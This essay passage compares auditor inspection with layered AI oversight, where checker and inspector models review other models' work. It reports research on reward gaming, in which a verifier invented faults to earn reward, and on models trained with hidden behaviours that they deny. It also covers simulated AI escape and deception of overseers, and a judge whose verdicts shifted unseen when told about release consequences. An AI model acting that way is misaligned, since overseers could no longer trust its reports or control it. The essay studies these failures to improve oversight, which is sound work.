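With so few audits, deficiency rates would be useless. But inspectors could examine every audit in depth, so auditors would gain nothing by guessing which ones inspectors would choose.

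AI auditors would be harder to discipline than accounting firms. When the SEC shut Borgers down, its clients could move to other accountants, but a developer whose auditor lost its accreditation might find nobody qualified to take over. A regulator would therefore be tempted to tolerate a poor auditor. An auditor that works for every major developer can compare their practices, but any weakness in its methods will affect its audits of all of them.

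### Finding out who was wrong

Companies eventually restate some of the accounts that auditors wrongly approved, which exposes the auditors' mistakes. But the most important claims in AI audits concern disasters that have not happened, so a wrong conclusion may never be discovered.

If an auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 5%, there is still a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one (0.95^10), compared with 90% if the auditor was right. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of the auditor's skill, and few people would want to wait for a catastrophe to test the estimate.

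Narrower claims can turn out to be wrong much sooner. Anthropic discovered that one of its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months. It then revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An inspector could use this revision, which was much like a restatement of financial accounts, to ask whether any outside reviewer had examined the filter during those months, what evidence they had seen and why they had missed the gap.

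Auditors could make such comparisons easier by recording specific, dated claims, such as which traffic a filter covered or what share of planted attacks a monitor caught. An oversight body could keep a public list of the claims that later proved false and the auditors who approved them. The list would depend on companies disclosing their mistakes, so the law would have to require disclosure too.

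## Layered review among AI models

AI models now write more code, text and mathematics than people can read, so companies often have a second model check one model's work. A third model can inspect the checker, much as the PCAOB inspects an auditor. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, call this third model a meta-judge, or "judge of judges".

Suppose one model, the writer, makes changes to a company's software. A second, the checker, reads each change and approves or rejects it. A third, the inspector, reads some of the approved changes and the checker's reasons, then judges whether each approval was justified.

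### What the third model adds

Suppose the writer produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are flawed. The checker catches 800 of these and raises no false alarms, so it passes 9,200 outputs, including 200 flawed ones. The inspector opens a random 5% of the passed outputs, or 460. About 10 of them are flawed, and an inspector that detects 70% of flaws will find about 7.

That still leaves 193 flawed outputs, so the sampling has removed very few errors. Its main use is to show how good the checker is:

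*estimated missed flaws = flaws the inspector found ÷ (share of passed outputs inspected × inspector's detection rate)*

Here the estimate is 7 ÷ (5% × 70%), or 200, which implies that the checker catches 800 flaws in 1,000. The estimate is rough because chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer than seven, so the checker's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 91%.

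The findings can also help improve the checker. Perhaps most of the seven flaws are in code that fails when a file is empty, and the company retrains the checker to look for this. If the detection rate rises from 80% to 90%, the checker will miss 100 fewer flaws in the next 10,000 outputs, more than the seven the inspector removed directly.

Suppose the inspector tends to overlook the same flaws as the checker, and finds only 2 of the 10. A company that still believes the inspector detects 70% of flaws will estimate that the checker missed 57 flaws and caught 93%, although the checker's true rate is still 80%. The 70% may be correct for flaws in general, but the formula requires the inspector's detection rate for flaws the checker missed, which could be much lower.

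The company could do more harm by using the inspector to choose between checkers. Suppose checker A misses 200 flaws and the inspector can recognise 140 of them, while checker B misses 300 and the inspector can recognise only 60. In a 5% sample, the inspector will find about seven of A's misses and three of B's, so the company will choose B, the worse checker.

### How often models make the same mistakes

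Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

*effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors]*

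The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time. The panel's majority vote was never much better than the best single judge, and on two other sets of questions it was worse.

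Ambiguous sentences, on which reasonable people disagree, may cause some of these errors. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because human annotators had 5.8 effective votes by the same calculation.

Choosing an inspector from a different developer than the checker's should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. A company that upgrades both its checker and its inspector may therefore have fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may be missed by both.

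*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a different reviewer helps find errors, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude's own review.

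The same concern arises when people use AI to review scientific papers. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used software that detects AI-written text to sort reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. In the latest two years, the criticisms in two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than those in two unflagged reviews. The detector can be wrong, and reviewers who rely on AI may also differ in other ways from those who don't. But three AI-written reviews of a paper may well contain fewer distinct criticisms than three written by people.

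### Planting errors to test a reviewer

A company can measure how well its checker works without trusting an inspector by planting flaws and counting how many the checker catches. If it plants 200 and the checker catches 160, the estimated detection rate for flaws of that kind is 80%, and the true rate is probably between 74% and 86%. That range is much narrower than the one the company got from inspecting 460 outputs.

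For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting key passages. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, and none of the systems' reviews raised the question of whether they had.

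The combined score seems to conflict with Kohli's finding that extra judges add little, but the two tests combine the models differently. Kohli took a majority vote, so a single model that was right could not overrule eight that were wrong. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it. A company that mainly wants to catch flaws should therefore follow up any credible objection, even if only one reviewer raises it.

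This produces more comments for someone to check. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been right, because the papers also had flaws that were not planted, but Litvak did not measure false alarms.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also gave the AI reviewers clean copies of the papers to measure false positives, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. The choice of model mattered most. Three leading models with the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected.

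Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read the papers an author cites. It caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. The false-positive rates for mathematics are less reliable, because the researchers used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which objections were mistaken. A fault in that module could have affected both the reviews and the assessment of them.

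Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested review systems on planted contradictions and on real mistakes, and every system did worse on the real ones. Human raters thought 34% of the planted contradictions did not fit smoothly into the surrounding text, which may have given them away. If a checker catches 80% of planted flaws but only 50% of real ones, a company that tests it only on planted flaws will expect it to miss 200 of 1,000 real flaws, but it will miss 500.

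Results also vary a lot between tests. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system, a small model, reported only 27% of the errors planted in the findings, results or conclusions of 115 papers. It sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. An inspector that read the log could have caught these omissions without finding the errors itself.

Researchers can also plant faults in a model's behaviour. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator was better at finding the behaviour when the researchers had instilled it with invented documents than when they had used demonstrations. An auditor's score therefore depends heavily on how researchers planted the fault, and it is unclear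 which method produces faults most like those that arise by accident.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A checker can reject a flawed output for a fault it doesn't have. If the inspector looks only at the verdict, the checker gets credit for luck, like an auditor who does no work and approves accounts that happen to be right.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 888 AI-written mathematical proofs that experts had marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound reason for rejection in only 55% of all invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a proof was valid. The researchers deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, and newer models may do better.

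Kong and colleagues gave another model the experts' own analysis of each proof and used it to grade these explanations. It agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. A company that already had such analyses would hardly need a checker, so this result is limited evidence of how well AI inspectors would work without them.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested how well AI models judge other models' use of software tools by comparing their judgements with a computed reference. The judges agreed with the reference less often on hard tasks, especially without an answer key. On one set of easy tasks, the six main judges agreed with it 81% to 90% of the time with a key and 85% to 87% without one. On hard tasks, agreement fell to between 73% and 78% with the key and between 69% and 73% without it.

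The inspector also needs the material the work was based on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it identified one that gave a price range.

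Access to the source mattered more than the quality of the judge. On a larger test, where guessing would score 0.5, the best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. On one dataset, seeing only the most relevant tenth of the source gave nearly all the benefit. An inspector that reads only the checker's explanation also lacks the source, so it should at least see the passages the checker relied on.

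Acting on uninformed criticism can make the work worse. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model's answers at first satisfied 84% of the user's requirements. After the model revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the requirements, they satisfied 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without any comments, the answers satisfied 87%. Most real judges would see at least the user's request, but comments from a judge that saw the request without the detailed requirements lowered the score nearly as much.

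### Whether reviewing a review is easier

If checking work is easier than doing it, checking a check may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this idea on 32 people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). Some answered multiple-choice questions directly, others read two answers and criticised them, and a third group read two of those critiques. Everyone gave a final answer, so the researchers could compare accuracy at each level.

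In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% one level higher. Part of this rise came from extra work, since each level builds on several earlier attempts. With about the same total effort, a majority vote scored 82% using direct answers and 87% using critiques, compared with 91% for a critique of critiques. The test had only 64 questions, so the gap between 87% and 91% is about three questions.

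The gains were also uneven when people reviewed the work of an AI model that was better than they were. On harder mathematics questions, nearly all the benefit came from the first review. People scored 44% alone, 69% when they reviewed the model's answers, 70% when they reviewed its critiques and 66% at the next level.

AI models gained much less from reviewing reviews, and they rarely recovered when everything they read was wrong. Given two wrong answers, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 14% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 1% of the time. Given two wrong critiques, they did so 5% and 2% of the time, respectively. An inspector matters most in these cases, because the earlier layers have already failed. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may recover more often.

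An inspector may approve a checker's work partly because a confident review is persuasive. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes a small pilot in which one model reported faults in code, a second checked the reports and a third made the final decision. The second model confirmed all 15 reports, including some borderline ones, and the third accepted them all. Nobody had planted false reports, so most of the 15 may have been correct. A better test would include some false ones. A company could also have the inspector judge the work before seeing the checker's verdict, then compare the two.

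Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a complete three-layer system for mathematics. One model writes a proof, a verifier lists its faults and scores it, and a meta-verifier judges whether those faults exist and justify the score. The researchers added the third layer because they had been rewarding the verifier only for matching experts' scores. It could get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a fault. They therefore changed the reward:

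*verifier's reward = correct format × closeness to the experts' score × meta-verifier's rating of the reasons*

The average rating of the verifier's explanations then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores became no more accurate. The explanations probably became more truthful, but the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write explanations that the meta-verifier rates highly.

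The researchers later used the system to label new proofs without human help. They ran the verifier many times on each proof, and the meta-verifier examined only the analyses that reported a fault. It could therefore remove false alarms but not discover a flaw that every analysis had missed. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result reflects the whole system, so it does not show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

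*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes another mathematics model whose developers used meta-verification only to prepare training data. The finished model solves problems without it. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the three-layer pipeline, where the inspector helps mainly by improving the checker.

### Chains of overseers

Some researchers hope to control very capable AI with a chain of models. People would start with a model they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that worked, they would trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next.

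Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would succeed. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They then rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use:

*overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))*

Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. When the final model was 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, the estimated success rates were:

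| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

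Extra steps help only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger, but overseers have an advantage worth 400 points. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps has a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. A second intermediate model lowers the overall chance to 56%. If overseers have no advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

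A chain is more fragile than the pipeline of writer, checker and inspector. If the inspector in the pipeline fails, the checker has still caught 800 flaws, but if one overseer in a chain fails, people may trust a dangerous model and use it to oversee all the later ones. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, with models playing a role, and calculated the results for longer chains, so their percentages are useful for comparing designs but not as forecasts.

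### What carries over from audit inspection

Regulators and AI companies both need to know whether a checker's approval means anything. They have quite different ways of finding out.

| | Inspecting auditors | Inspecting AI checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Inspectors open a small share of files | An inspector can reread every output |
| Known errors | Inspectors can't easily plant errors in a real audit | Testers can plant as many as they like |
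| Repetition | An audit happens once, and the auditor remembers it | A company can run the same check again with no memory of the first |
| Correction | The firm retrains staff and changes its procedures | The company retrains or replaces the model |
| Penalties | The auditor can lose clients, reputation and licence | The model has none of these to lose |
| Lack of independence | Clients pay auditors, and inspectors often come from audit firms | Models share developers, training data and errors |
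| Record | Working papers, which people can forge | Written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the verdict |

The clearest advantage of AI inspectors is that they can review every output. GPT-5.5 reviewed Litvak's papers for about 30 cents each. At that price, an inspector could reread all 9,200 passed outputs for less than $3,000. When rereading is this cheap, the inspector's independence from the checker matters more than the sample size. An inspector that detected 70% of the 200 remaining flaws would catch 140, while one that shared the checker's blind spots and detected only 20% would catch 40.

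Correcting a model is also more direct than correcting a person, because a company can apply a correction to every copy of its AI checker at once. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR in which AI commented on human reviewers' work. Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9% of those in the control group. Other researchers, who did not know which version was which, found the revised reviews clearer and more informative, but nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received comments did not change.

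Retraining a checker on planted errors can teach it to catch those kinds of errors without improving its other work, much as audit partners prepare for the inspections they expect. A company that trains its checker on one month's planted errors should test it with different kinds the next. It should also have people examine a random sample of the outputs that every model approved, because people are less likely to share the models' blind spots.

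Penalties do not deter a model in the way they deter a human auditor, because a model has no career to damage. The nearest equivalent is a reward during training, like the one Shao and colleagues gave their verifier. Any penalties have to fall on the company that runs the model, which has money and a reputation to lose.

Requiring fuller records is a common remedy in auditing, but it has had mixed results with models. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested reviewers that could override another model's proposal and required them to record an extra figure about the alternative they recommended. Over 288 cases, one reviewer found the best option 17 times, down from 23. Another found it 34 times, up from 24, but broke the rules more often.

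Even a detailed record may not show what influenced a verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether answers were safe, and sometimes added a sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote the answers. In the largest shift, a judge rated 33% of a set of subtly harmful answers as unsafe without the added sentence, but only 23% when it read that high scores would lead to the other model's release. Most of the shifts were smaller, and a few went in the opposite direction.

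The researchers searched 4,560 of that judge's explanations for words about these consequences and found none. An inspector that read the explanations would have had no reason to suspect the added sentence. The researchers could detect its influence only because they had run the same judge on the same answers without it. A company can run this kind of test on its AI checker as often as it likes, but PCAOB inspectors can't make an auditor repeat last year's audit with one fact changed.
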